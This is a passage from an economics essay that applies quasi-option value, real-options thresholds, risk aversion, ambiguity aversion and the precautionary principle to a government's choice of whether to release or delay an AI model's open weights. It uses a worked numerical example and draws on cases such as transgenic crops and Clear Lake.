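The other misreading is that QOV is a separate benefit of the thing preserved. Economists divide the total economic value of a forest into parts, such as the value of visiting it and the value people place on its mere existence, and some have added QOV as another part. The OECD chapter rejects this, as do Fisher and Hanemann, who agree with Freeman that QOV is a product of a properly structured analysis rather than an input to it. QOV corrects the mistake Henry had warned against, which is replacing uncertain quantities with their averages, so an analysis that already allows for learning doesn't need the correction.

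In the release example, waiting is worth 7.2, which already includes the QOV of 5.4. Adding the 5.4 again would give 12.6, which is too high. Even a government that knew the truth today and lost nothing to delay could expect only 0.8 × 10 = 8.

### How large it has proved

Estimates from real decisions are scarce, and most concern the environment. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, worked through a partly hypothetical example about a wild perennial relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. If breeders could use it to produce a perennial crop, farmers might grow maize more cheaply. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a one in four chance that preserving the plant's habitat would bring any such benefit, and put the largest possible benefit at $6.82 billion. On average, the future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Preservation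 could still turn out to be worth more, which gave a QOV of $0.328 billion. Developing the land at once would make sense only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preserving it by more than that amount. The QOV is large in absolute terms, but it is only about a tenth of the expected future benefits of development, so it would change the decision only if the immediate benefits of the two options were fairly close.

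Bulte, van Soest and colleagues (2002), in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, calculated how much primary rainforest the country should keep when the benefits to people who never use the forest are uncertain but rising. They found that uncertainty substantially strengthened the case for conservation, but that the upward trend in the benefits mattered more, as did whether other countries would pay Costa Rica for their share of them. Without such payments, some further deforestation might be justified. The OECD chapter concludes that QOV was considerably less important here than conventional valuation questions. It mentions an earlier study with a consistent result but warns that there is too little evidence to generalise.

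The same could easily be true of AI. If the harm in the release example were 60 instead of 30, the NPV of release would be 8 − 12 = −4, and the government would hold the model back today even without considering quasi-option value. An analyst might therefore do better to check the size of the harm than to refine q.

Economists found much larger effects at Clear Lake, a polluted lake in Iowa. In *Willingness to Pay and the Cost of Commitment*, Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008) asked local people what they would pay for cleaner water. Some faced a now-or-never decision, while others could put off the decision until more information was available. Those who could wait were willing to pay significantly less for the improvement now. The difference is a "commitment cost", the discount people need before they will give up the chance to learn first, and it plays much the same role as QOV. According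 to the OECD chapter, it was more than 75 percent of average willingness to pay, in a sample of only 158 people.

*The Effect of Future Availability of Information on Willingness to Pay* (Corrigan 2001) describes one such survey, sent to 900 households in the two towns on the lake. Some questionnaires asked people to vote on a clean-up plan as if this were their last chance. Others said that if the plan was voted down, researchers would study the lake further and there would be a second vote one or five years later. Average willingness to pay was $1,152 in the first group and 42 percent lower, at $665, in the second.

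These figures are suggestive but not a firm measure of what learning is worth. The votes were hypothetical, and people may find it easier to refuse a tax when they know they will get a second chance, whether or not they expect to learn anything. The theory also predicts that greater uncertainty raises the commitment cost. Corrigan tested this by telling some people that the water would become clear to a depth of between 2 and 12 feet, and others between 6 and 8 feet. The estimated discount was smaller with the wider range, though not by a statistically significant amount. He suggests that people were mainly unsure how much they would enjoy a cleaner lake, which the survey could not vary.

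At Clear Lake, the irreversible step was paying for the clean-up, so the chance to learn was a reason to leave the water dirty for longer.

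## Real options: how much better than its cost an irreversible step must be

In the release example, the government can wait only once, and it learns whatever it is going to learn within the year. Many investors can put off a project for as long as they like and watch the market in the meantime, so they also have to decide when to stop waiting. Economists call such opportunities real options. The best-known result about them is that an investor who can't undo a project should often wait until it is worth far more than it costs.

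### What the investor gives up

Pindyck's widget factory costs $800 and is worth $1,100, so the firm gains $300 by building it today. Suppose the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price of a widget rises from $100 to $150. The factory will then be worth $1,650, for a gain of $850. An even chance of that gain a year from now is worth $386 today at a discount rate of 10 percent.

The opportunity to invest is therefore worth $386 to a firm that keeps it. If the firm builds today, it spends $800 and gives up this opportunity, so the full cost is $1,186, or $86 more than the factory is worth. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642, which means the factory must be worth more than about 1.7 times its cost.

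Traders call an option "in the money" when its holder would gain by exercising it now. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, explain that an option to invest is in the money when the investment's net present value (NPV) is positive, but that the investor should wait until it is "deep in the money". The NPV is then large enough to make up for losing the chance to learn more by waiting.

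### The threshold

The widget price changes once and then stays put. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to invest if the uncertainty never ends. In the simpler version that Pindyck presents, the project costs a fixed amount I, and its value V keeps rising and falling by random percentages (a "geometric Brownian motion"). The investor always knows today's V but never knows where it will go next. Three numbers describe the situation:

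- σ (sigma) is the volatility of V, the standard deviation of its percentage changes over a year.
- ρ (rho) is the discount rate, the yearly return that the investor requires.
- δ (delta) is the yearly cost of waiting as a share of V. It equals ρ minus the average growth rate of V.

Pindyck compares δ to the dividend on a share, which goes to the shareholder and not to someone who holds an option to buy the share. For a block of flats, δ would be the rent an investor misses by not owning the building yet.

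The investor's best plan is to pick a trigger value V* and invest when V first reaches it. A higher trigger brings a larger profit, V* − I, but the investor will probably have to wait longer for it and may never get it. On average, $1 that arrives when V first reaches V* is worth (V/V*)^β today, where β (beta) is the positive root of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (ρ − δ)β − ρ = 0.

This equation expresses the requirement that the option, which pays nothing while the investor holds it, must gain value at the rate ρ on average. The opportunity to invest is then worth

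(V* − I) × (V/V*)^β.

Suppose that V and I are both 1 and β is 2. A trigger of 1.5 makes the opportunity worth 0.5/1.5², or 0.22. A trigger of 2 makes it worth 0.25, and a trigger of 3 takes it back down to 0.22. The best trigger is 2. The general solution is

V* = β/(β − 1) × I.

As long as waiting costs something, β is greater than 1, and so is the multiple β/(β − 1). If ρ and δ are both 0.04, the equation for β reduces to β(β − 1) = 0.08/σ². At a volatility of 0.2, the right side is 2, so β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost. At a volatility of 0.4, the right side is 0.5, so β is about 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. The table also includes higher costs of waiting, with ρ still at 0.04.

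| Volatility σ | Multiple if δ = 0.04 | Multiple if δ = 0.08 | Multiple if δ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Pindyck considers volatilities of 0.2 and 0.3 conservative for many projects, and McDonald and Siegel found that waiting until a project is worth twice its cost could be right at "surprisingly reasonable" parameter values. But such multiples depend on a low cost of waiting, δ. As δ grows, the rule approaches the ordinary NPV rule, and if δ were zero the investor would never invest.

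Greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable but also makes the investor slower to use it. Pindyck thinks this helps explain why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore drilling rights but spent less on developing oil fields in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict.

### The bad news principle

Suppose the good price for widgets next year were $1,000 instead of $150. The factory's NPV would rise from $300 to $4,550, but waiting would still be better than building now, and by the same $86. A firm that waits will still build the factory if the price rises, so it collects the high price from next year on, just as it would if it had built now. By waiting, it loses the $100 from this year's widget, but it saves an average of $36 by paying for the factory later if the price rises, and an average of $150 by not building if the price falls.

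But the bad price matters a great deal. If it were $70 instead of $50, the firm would save much less by staying out, so it should build today.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived the general rule. An investor should go ahead only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. The rule does not depend on how good the good news might be, and the published version (1983) calls this the "bad news principle".

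Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, shows that the principle also holds in the standard model with a threshold. A higher σ spreads V in both directions, but only the downward spread gives the investor a reason to wait. So a regulation that cuts only profits above the level at which firms would already invest does not make them wait longer, even though it makes the project less valuable. In the experiment reported in *Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders*, the decisions of students and traders broadly fitted the principle.

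In the release example, delaying a benign model loses 1, with probability 0.8, so the expected loss from delay is 0.8. Releasing today risks a mistake of size 30 with probability 0.2, an expected loss of 6. Waiting is therefore better by 5.2, as before. The benefit of a benign model affects the timing here only because a year's delay removes a tenth of it. If a benign release were worth 20 instead of 10, the expected loss from delay would be 1.6, still far below 6. The benefit would have to exceed 75 for release today to be better than waiting, while under the NPV rule anything above 7.5 would be enough.

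People who want to release the model now therefore need to show that delay would destroy a large part of the good a benign model would do, or that the year's research would not reveal a harmful model. Showing only that a benign model would do a lot of good does not justify immediate release.

### Are the two option values the same?

The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the highest expected payoff when one can act now or wait, learn more and then decide, minus the highest expected payoff when one must act now or never. In the release example it is 7.2 − 2 = 5.2, while QOV is 5.4. Economists disagreed for several years about whether the two values should differ.

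Fisher argued in a working paper, published in 2000, that the two values are formally equivalent, which would have let environmental economists borrow results from the much larger literature on investment. He put the costs and benefits of developing land into Dixit and Pindyck's formulas, then subtracted the best result without learning from the best result with it. The value of acting now appears in both, so he cancelled it, but it cancels only if waiting is the better choice in both cases. A government that will learn nothing should release the model today, for 2, rather than next year, for 1.8. The best result with learning is 7.2, so Fisher's subtraction gives 7.2 − 2 = 5.2, while the QOV is 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4.

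In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005), Mensink and Requate pointed out that the proof was flawed. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into QOV and a "pure postponement value", which is what the decision-maker gains or loses by waiting without learning. In the release example, the postponement value is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. Fisher conceded the point in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). Hanemann had already distinguished QOV from Bernanke's version of option value in 1989.

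Traeger gives a formula that covers every case. It amounts to

Dixit–Pindyck value = QOV + SOV − NPV,

except that a negative NPV counts as zero, and so does a negative result. If the probability of harm is 0.3, for example, the NPV is −2 and SOV is zero, so both option values are 6.3. They can also come apart completely. For Traeger's project that costs 1 and returns 4 or nothing, with a delay factor of 0.6, QOV is 0.3 but the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, because the investor should go ahead at once.

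The Dixit–Pindyck value is easier to use as a decision rule. If it is positive, one should wait, and if it is zero, one should follow the NPV. The 2015 paper concludes that QOV has little practical use, since one must add SOV to it and then compare the sum with the NPV to reach the same decision.

Traeger agrees about the decision rule but prefers QOV and SOV for showing the trade-off, because they separate what is gained by learning from what is lost by waiting. That seems the stronger consideration in AI policy, where people disagree about both. Someone told only that waiting is worth 5.2 more than release can't tell what this depends on. Splitting the figure into 5.4 gained from learning and 0.2 lost to delay shows that the case for waiting depends almost entirely on the research, so people can ask whether the research would work.

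### Genetically modified crops

Economists have used the threshold to judge the release of a technology at least once before. In 1998 the European Union in effect stopped approving genetically modified crops. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, asked whether this was right for a sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller. Farmers would gain from cheaper weed control, but only while they grew the new beet. Its genes might spread to wild relatives, and wildlife might suffer, and giving up the crop would not reverse these effects.

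Since nobody knew how large the irreversible costs were, Demont and colleagues turned the rule around and calculated how large they could be before release became a mistake. The maximum is

I* = R + W ÷ [β/(β − 1)],

where W is the reversible gain and R is the irreversible benefit, mainly from using less pesticide and fuel. For the EU as a whole, W was €199 per hectare a year, R was €1.59 and the multiple was 1.67, so the tolerable cost was €121 per hectare. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have tolerated about €201.

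The tolerable cost over the whole area was €103 million a year, or €0.69 per household, against forgone gains of €169 million. The multiple ranged from 1.25 in France to 3.69 in Finland. When the economists instead added up farm incomes across the EU first, national fluctuations largely cancelled out, so the multiple fell to 1.04 and the tolerable cost rose to €1.10 per household.

The calculation did not settle whether to release the crops. In 2003, Demont and colleagues doubted that the average household would accept the loss of biodiversity for about a euro a year, which favoured the moratorium. The threshold had hardly changed by a later chapter, *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, but there the same three economists doubted that the environmental cost would exceed it, which favoured release. Their doubt had shifted from how people value a loss to how large the loss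 would be.

Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, applied the method to genetically modified maize. For an insect-resistant variety, the tolerable cost ranged from about €2 million a year in Portugal to €54 million in France. This was at least 72 times the irreversible benefits from using less pesticide and fuel, so Wesseler and colleagues doubted that the real costs could be so high. But the tolerable cost was below €1 per person in every country, which they saw as a reason to postpone introducing the maize. This second argument is weak on its own, because any national total looks small when divided among millions of people, and so would the environmental damage.

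A more serious limitation is that the sugar beet study treats the irreversible cost as fixed and known when it derives the threshold. The multiple comes from the volatility of farmers' margins between 1973 and 1995, so it reflects uncertainty about the profits from beet, although the dispute was mostly about the harm.

### What carries over to AI

An irreversible step should have to meet a stricter test than a positive NPV, regardless of the model's details. The particular multiples of cost that the step must be worth depend on those details and are hard to justify for AI.

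Pindyck's preferred method values the option by comparing it with assets whose prices move with V. He warns that a new product unrelated to existing ones may have no such assets. An analyst can still solve the problem, but then has no theory for determining the correct discount rate. The benefit to society of publishing a model's weights has no market price and no long record from which to estimate σ. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.4 can almost double the multiple. *Real Options Analysis*, a critique of the methods that consultants and academics recommend, warns that choosing an unsuitable approach is easy and can lead to bad investments.

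The loss from waiting is a little easier to judge. AI models become outdated quickly, so a year's delay may lose 30 percent or more of a release's value. With δ at 0.30, the multiple is only 1.3 even at a volatility of 0.4. Anyone who cites the twice-the-cost rule to argue for delaying an AI release is probably assuming a product that keeps its value much longer.

However, news about AI may not arrive in the small steps the model assumes. A test may suddenly show that an AI system can help someone build a weapon. Economists can handle such jumps in principle. *Universal Bad News Principle* solves investment problems in which payoffs jump as well as drift, and *Real options and the universal bad news principle* expresses the resulting rules in terms of record low payoffs. But an analyst still has to estimate how likely and how large the jumps are, and a history with few jumps provides little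 evidence about either.

The release example offers a rougher alternative, in which all the news comes from one test. If the test catches a harmful model with probability q and never raises a false alarm, the government should release the model today only if the expected benefit is more than

1 + qk/(1 − k)

times the expected harm, where k is the delay factor. With a k of 0.7, the multiple is 3.3 for a perfect test, about 2.2 for one that catches half of all harmful models, and about 1.2 for one that catches a tenth. A 30 percent yearly cost of waiting can thus go with a multiple of 1.3 or of 3.3, depending on whether the news trickles in or a single test settles the matter.

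Whether to wait also depends on how reversible the release is. Dixit and Pindyck stress that the reason to wait comes from being able to act later, and that irreversibility matters because it removes a second option, to pull out. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, found that the chance to expand later generally makes a firm less willing to invest now, while the chance to withdraw makes it more willing. In the release example, free withdrawal makes releasing the model today worth 7.4, slightly more than the 7.2 from waiting. An investment threshold for open weights therefore can't simply be applied to a hosted model.

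The standard model also assumes that V never falls below zero, so the investor can lose at most I and can still make later decisions. A harmful AI model could do far more damage than it cost to build, and in the worst case might leave people unable to make any further choices. To include the value of those choices in the harm, suppose that they are worth 1,000 and that one harmful model in ten would end them all. The probability that release ends them is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the expected loss is 20, and the NPV of release falls from +2 to −18.

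With numbers like these, the government would refuse to release the model today even if it ignored option value. Before, it would have released the model after any clean test, however weak, but now a clean result could justify release only if the test catches more than about 69 percent of harmful models, including the catastrophic ones. That threshold depends heavily on the one in ten and the 1,000, neither of which can be estimated from farm records or share prices.

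## How this case for caution differs from risk aversion

The governments in the calculations so far have cared only about expected value, yet they often did better by waiting. Risk aversion, which means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same expected value, is a different reason for caution. People easily confuse the two reasons because either can lead a government to hold a model back today. But they can justify different decisions next year, and different evidence bears on each.

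### Taking the conditions away

Suppose two governments face the release example. One is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average result. The other counts every loss double, which is a simple form of risk aversion. It would turn down an even chance of winning or losing 10, because the possible loss weighs on it like 20. For this government, releasing the model today is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 8 − 12 = −4.

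If nobody will learn anything by waiting, the risk-neutral government releases the model now, because release is worth 2 now and only 1.8 next year. The risk-averse government refuses now and will refuse again next year, when release would be worth −3.6 to it, and every year after that unless the odds change.

Now suppose that the year will reveal whether the model is harmful, but that the government could withdraw a released model without further loss. As before, a harmful model does 3 units of damage in its first year. For the risk-neutral government, release is worth 7.4 and waiting 7.2, so it releases the model and withdraws it if harm appears. The risk-averse government counts the 3 units of damage as 6, which lowers the value of release to 6.8, so it prefers to wait. Risk aversion can therefore be a reason to delay even a step that is easy to undo.

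If both governments can learn more by waiting and cannot withdraw the model after release, both wait, and both release it if the news is good. An observer who saw only the delay could not tell whether the reason was risk aversion or quasi-option value.

The two governments can still disagree after a clean test result if the test is weak. The risk-neutral government will release a model if the probability of harm is below 0.25, while the risk-averse one needs it to be below one in seven, or about 0.14. A clean result from a test that catches half of all harmful models lowers the probability to 0.11, and both governments release the model. If the test catches only one in five, a clean result leaves the probability at 0.17, so the risk-neutral government releases the model and the risk-averse one refuses. The risk-averse government would release it only after a clean result from a test that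 catches more than a third of harmful models.

Risk aversion can justify refusing permanently, while option value can justify only a delay that could yield new information. People who call for a delay because of option value have to accept release if the results are good enough. If the year passes, the research fails and no better research is likely, their argument no longer supports waiting, and a risk-neutral government should release the model for the remaining 1.8.

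People can argue from risk aversion without a research programme, but they need to say how much more heavily losses should count than gains, and why. In this example, any weight on losses above four thirds makes releasing the model today worse than never releasing it.

### An older meaning of "option value"

Ten years before Arrow and Fisher's paper, economists began to discuss a different option value, which does come from risk aversion. The idea goes back to Weisbrod (1964), who argued in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* that society may gain by subsidising some goods that private firms can't supply at a profit. For example, people who might never visit a park may still be willing to pay to keep it open in case they want to go.

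According to the OECD chapter, later economists defined option value in this older sense more precisely, as option price minus expected consumer surplus. A person's option price is the most they would pay now for a good they might want later. Their expected consumer surplus is the average benefit they would get from using the good, minus what they would pay to use it.

Option value can be positive or negative, and in this invented example it is positive. A woman has an even chance of losing her job next year, and if she does, each dollar will matter three times as much to her. She will visit the park only if she loses her job, because she could then no longer afford to travel further. The visit would be worth $40 to her, so her expected surplus is $20. If she pays a price p whatever happens, she comes out 40 − p ahead if she loses her job and p behind if she keeps it. She breaks even when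 3 × (40 − p) = p, so her option price is $30. Her option value is the difference between that price and her expected surplus, or +$10.

If she would instead visit only when she still had her job, the equation becomes 40 − p = 3p, so her option price is $10 and her option value is −$10. Paying for the park would now take money from her when she needs it most.

If a dollar mattered equally to the woman in both cases, her option value would be zero. This older kind of option value is therefore a risk premium, and Graham-Tomasi's 1993 review also traces it to risk aversion. The woman never learns anything that would change her choice, and she has no decision to postpone. Quasi-option value (QOV) does not depend on risk aversion. It also can't be negative when economists measure it as the gain from learning after holding back, though Graham-Tomasi notes that it can be when they measure it as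 a tax on the irreversible step. According to the OECD chapter, the evidence suggests that leaving out the older kind causes no major errors in practice.

### When more risk aversion means less restraint

The two reasons for caution don't always reinforce each other. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed that a more risk-averse society can hold back less while it waits for evidence when harm builds up over time, as it does with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

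In their model, a society uses a product that may turn out to be toxic. It uses c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. A share d of the first amount stays in the environment, so total exposure in the second period is dc₁ + c₂, and each unit of exposure does damage x. Nobody knows x at first, but scientists report on it before the society chooses c₂. The society chooses c₁ to maximise

u(c₁) + E[max v(c₂ − x(dc₁ + c₂))],

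where u and v convert consumption into utility, a measure of how well off people are. Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that face the same risk today, one of which expects better science. They asked whether that society should use less of the product now.

The prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if prudence (P) is more than twice absolute risk aversion (A). Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, where v is the utility of consumption, measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people have more. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly people respond to a riskier future by saving more.

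Economists often assume that relative risk aversion, which is A multiplied by consumption c, is a constant γ. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With constant γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so P exceeds 2A only if γ is below 1. If it can cut back freely later, a society with a γ of 2 should therefore use more of the suspect product today if it expects the science to improve.

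Gollier and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Better science lets the society adjust its later use to the true danger, so it expects to be better off and worries less about the future. This wealth effect favours using more now. But the society will also respond more strongly to what scientists find, which makes its future more variable. A prudent society prepares for that by using less now.

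The effect of better science on caution reverses at a γ of 1. Suppose that better science is equivalent to making everything the society sets aside go 21 percent further. An extra unit set aside then brings 1.21 units, but the society will also be 21 percent richer when it gets them, which divides the value of each unit by 1.21 to the power γ. Setting a unit aside therefore becomes 10 percent more valuable at a γ of 0.5, stays equally valuable at 1, and becomes 17 percent less valuable at 2. A very risk-averse society sets less aside now because better science will already protect it later.

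So far, this society can clean up as fast as it likes. Gollier and colleagues then barred c₂ from falling below zero, so that the toxic stock could shrink only at its natural rate. This constraint introduces quasi-option value, which they found always favours restraint. In their simulations, the damage per unit was either 0.8 or 1.15, with equal chances at first, and the most informative science could shift the odds to 70:30. When γ was 0.5, the prospect of such science cut first-period use from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. When γ was 1, only irreversibility made a difference. When γ was 2, the two effects opposed each other, and better science could either raise or lower first-period use.

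It is hard to say which case is realistic, because Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. Their condition is also conclusive only for a particular family of utility functions, small risks, or risks with two possible outcomes. Otherwise, the answer can depend on the details of the risk.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a more general condition. Better information makes later beliefs more spread out. In the release example, a perfect test will move the probability of harm from 0.2 to either 0 or 1, while a test that catches half of all harmful models will move it to either 0.11 or 1. The condition concerns how much a slightly larger step today would add to the best result achievable later, given beliefs at that point. If spreading out those beliefs lowers this amount on average, the prospect of better information favors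 a smaller step today. If it raises the amount, a larger step is better. If it can do either, there is no general answer.

One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways but can never turn it back into farmland. Leaving one more acre unpaved helps her only if later news makes her wish she had paved less, since otherwise she can pave it then. More informative news makes such regret more likely to matter, so she paves less today. In another example, a saver will learn more about the return on a later investment. Spending is also irreversible, but better information leads her to spend less today only if her relative risk aversion is below 1. Gollier and colleagues found the same threshold.

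Epstein also considered a choice between taking a fully irreversible step and not taking it. In that case, the prospect of better information never makes the step more attractive, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Publishing a model's weights is such a choice, so risk aversion can't overturn the case for waiting in the release example. The complication is more relevant to harms that grow with use. For instance, if reliance on AI tools gradually weakened people's skills, a very risk-averse public might reasonably use the tools more freely now because it trusted researchers to tell it when to cut back.

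### A known risk of extinction

Risk aversion has a more familiar effect on whether to accept a gamble whose odds are already known. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In one version of the model, AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, or makes consumption infinite immediately, but has a one-off chance of killing everyone at the start. AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

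| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The drop between the first two rows is steep because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. With a γ of 2 and today's consumption set at 1, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make people only a sixth better off. If consumption would otherwise stay the same, they should accept at most a one-in-seven risk (about 14 percent) to get it. Ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

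When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. Longer lives change the answer so much because the ceiling that exists when γ is above 1 doesn't limit their value, and the years of life people gain are the same kind of thing they stand to lose.

In a simpler version, society chooses how long to run an AI that brings 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, it should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. But if the risk is 2 percent a year, even the society with logarithmic utility should never start. The conclusions are very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well, and Jones describes the annual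 risks as made up for illustration.

All the caution in this model comes from the shape of the utility function, because nobody learns anything. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until the risk is lower, but leaves this option out of the model. Suppose the first version included it, with γ equal to 2 and an extinction risk of 4 percent, just below the 4.9 percent limit for fast growth. Using the AI at once raises expected welfare by 0.9 percent compared with never using it. If a year's research would reveal whether the AI is fatal, waiting for the result raises it by 4.7 percent. The research would need to catch only about 3 percent of fatal systems for waiting to be better. So even a society willing to accept the risk may have good reason to wait.

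A society might also pay to reduce the risk. A later chapter, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on this can be justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if society gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral, so an extra unit of consumption is always worth the same to her. She still limits use of the new technology, because some industries may be unable to give it up if it proves harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a "precautionary motive". If every industry could switch back, she would use the new technology wherever it was more productive than the old one.

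Someone who thinks Jones's limits are too strict or too lax should therefore question γ, the value of life or the prospect of longer lives. Settling those questions would do little to resolve a disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman, which would depend on how hard the technology is to abandon and how soon its harms would become known.

### Which precautionary principle?

The precautionary principle appears in treaties and national laws in several forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. France's Barnier law of 1995 is similar, but it covers damage that is both serious and irreversible and allows measures "at an acceptable cost".

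Option value partly supports these versions. Both cover irreversible harm and take account of what prevention costs, and an early measure can keep a choice open until the science improves. The Rio wording also covers serious but reversible harm, where option value gives much less reason to hold back. But neither wording requires that anyone expect to learn more, and a risk-neutral government that doesn't expect to has no option-value reason to hold back. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that irreversibility supports precaution, but that the economic basis for a general rule is weak because of other effects, such as those in the model of the toxic product.

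The version of precaution that best fits this case is a temporary one. In *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, Treich (2000) amends the old saying "when in doubt, abstain" to mean that people in doubt should abstain from a risky, final decision and choose a prudent, provisional one. Treich notes that the European Commission also wants precautionary measures reviewed as new data come in, and gives the example of genetically modified crops. After earlier restrictions, the European Parliament voted in April 2000 to allow contained cultivation again, under ten-year approvals that authorities could revise if research revealed new dangers or benefits. A comparable rule for AI might delay an open-weight release for a year, specify the tests to run in that time, and lapse unless the government renewed it.

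Option value does not support the unamended saying, or a ban that lasts until someone proves a technology safe. After a clean result from the test that catches half of all harmful models, an 11 percent chance of harm remains, but releasing the model is now worth 8/9 × 9 − 1/9 × 27 = 5. A government that insisted on proof would give up that value, perhaps forever.

Option value supports waiting only if waiting postpones the irreversible step. Treich recalls that scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, but that governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, until 1987. They had waited for better evidence while the emissions continued. Similarly, a government that delays regulating open weights until it knows more does not keep its options open if developers continue to publish them.

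A stricter rule may still have other justifications. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the precautionary principle could safeguard against opportunistic decision-makers whom society can't monitor well. This might apply to a developer that profits from releasing a model and also runs the tests that determine whether the model can be released. Even a risk-neutral government could sensibly demand stronger proof from such a developer, because a clean result is weaker evidence when the tester has a stake in the outcome.

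## Waiting when the probabilities themselves are unknown

In the release example, everyone accepts that the model has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. A real government might hear 5 percent from one adviser and 40 percent from another, and have no record of similar models to show which estimate is closer. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where people know the odds.

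Many people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) recounts a choice that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather draw from the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability can justify both preferences, because if the chance of red in the second urn is below a half, the chance of black must be above a half.

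### A range in place of a number

A government that doesn't know the probability of harm can work with a set of probabilities it finds plausible, such as everything from 0.05 to 0.4. One rule is to calculate the expected value of each act at every probability in the set, then choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Economists call someone who follows this rule ambiguity-averse.

| Choice | Value if the chance of harm is 0.05 | Value if it is 0.4 |
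|---|---|---|
| Release today | 8 | −6 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 8.55 | 5.4 |

An ambiguity-averse government should wait if it will learn the truth during the year, because waiting is then worth at least 5.4, and should refuse the model if it will learn nothing. The government is averse to unknown odds rather than to risk, since it would accept any gamble with known odds and a positive average result.

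Weak tests are less useful to this government than to one that is sure of the probability. If a test catches half of all harmful models, a clean result lowers its range of probabilities to between 0.03 and 0.25. Release only breaks even at 0.25, so the government needs a test that catches more than half. A government sure that the probability was 0.2 would wait even for a test that caught one in twenty.

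The adviser who said 5 percent has no influence on this, because the worst case always comes from the other end of the range. The result therefore depends heavily on which estimates the government includes in the set. Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, build the set from scientific theories, each of which implies its own probabilities. New theories can join the set, and refuted ones leave it. The theories may agree on some probabilities but not others. In one of their examples, the chance of some bad outcome is exactly 50 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe could be 1 or 5 percent. Experts on AI might similarly agree on how often a model helps with cyberattacks but not on how often such an attack would become a disaster.

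Judging by the worst case is also only one attitude to ambiguity. In *Investment under Ambiguity with the Best and Worst in Mind*, Schröder gives some weight to the best case as well, and finds that even slight optimism can bring an investment forward. In the release example, a government that gives the best case a weight of w values release today at 14w − 6 and waiting to learn the truth at 5.4 + 3.15w, so waiting is better whatever w is. But if a year's delay reduces the value by 30 percent instead of 10, releasing today is better when w is above about 0.88.

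### More risk and more ambiguity

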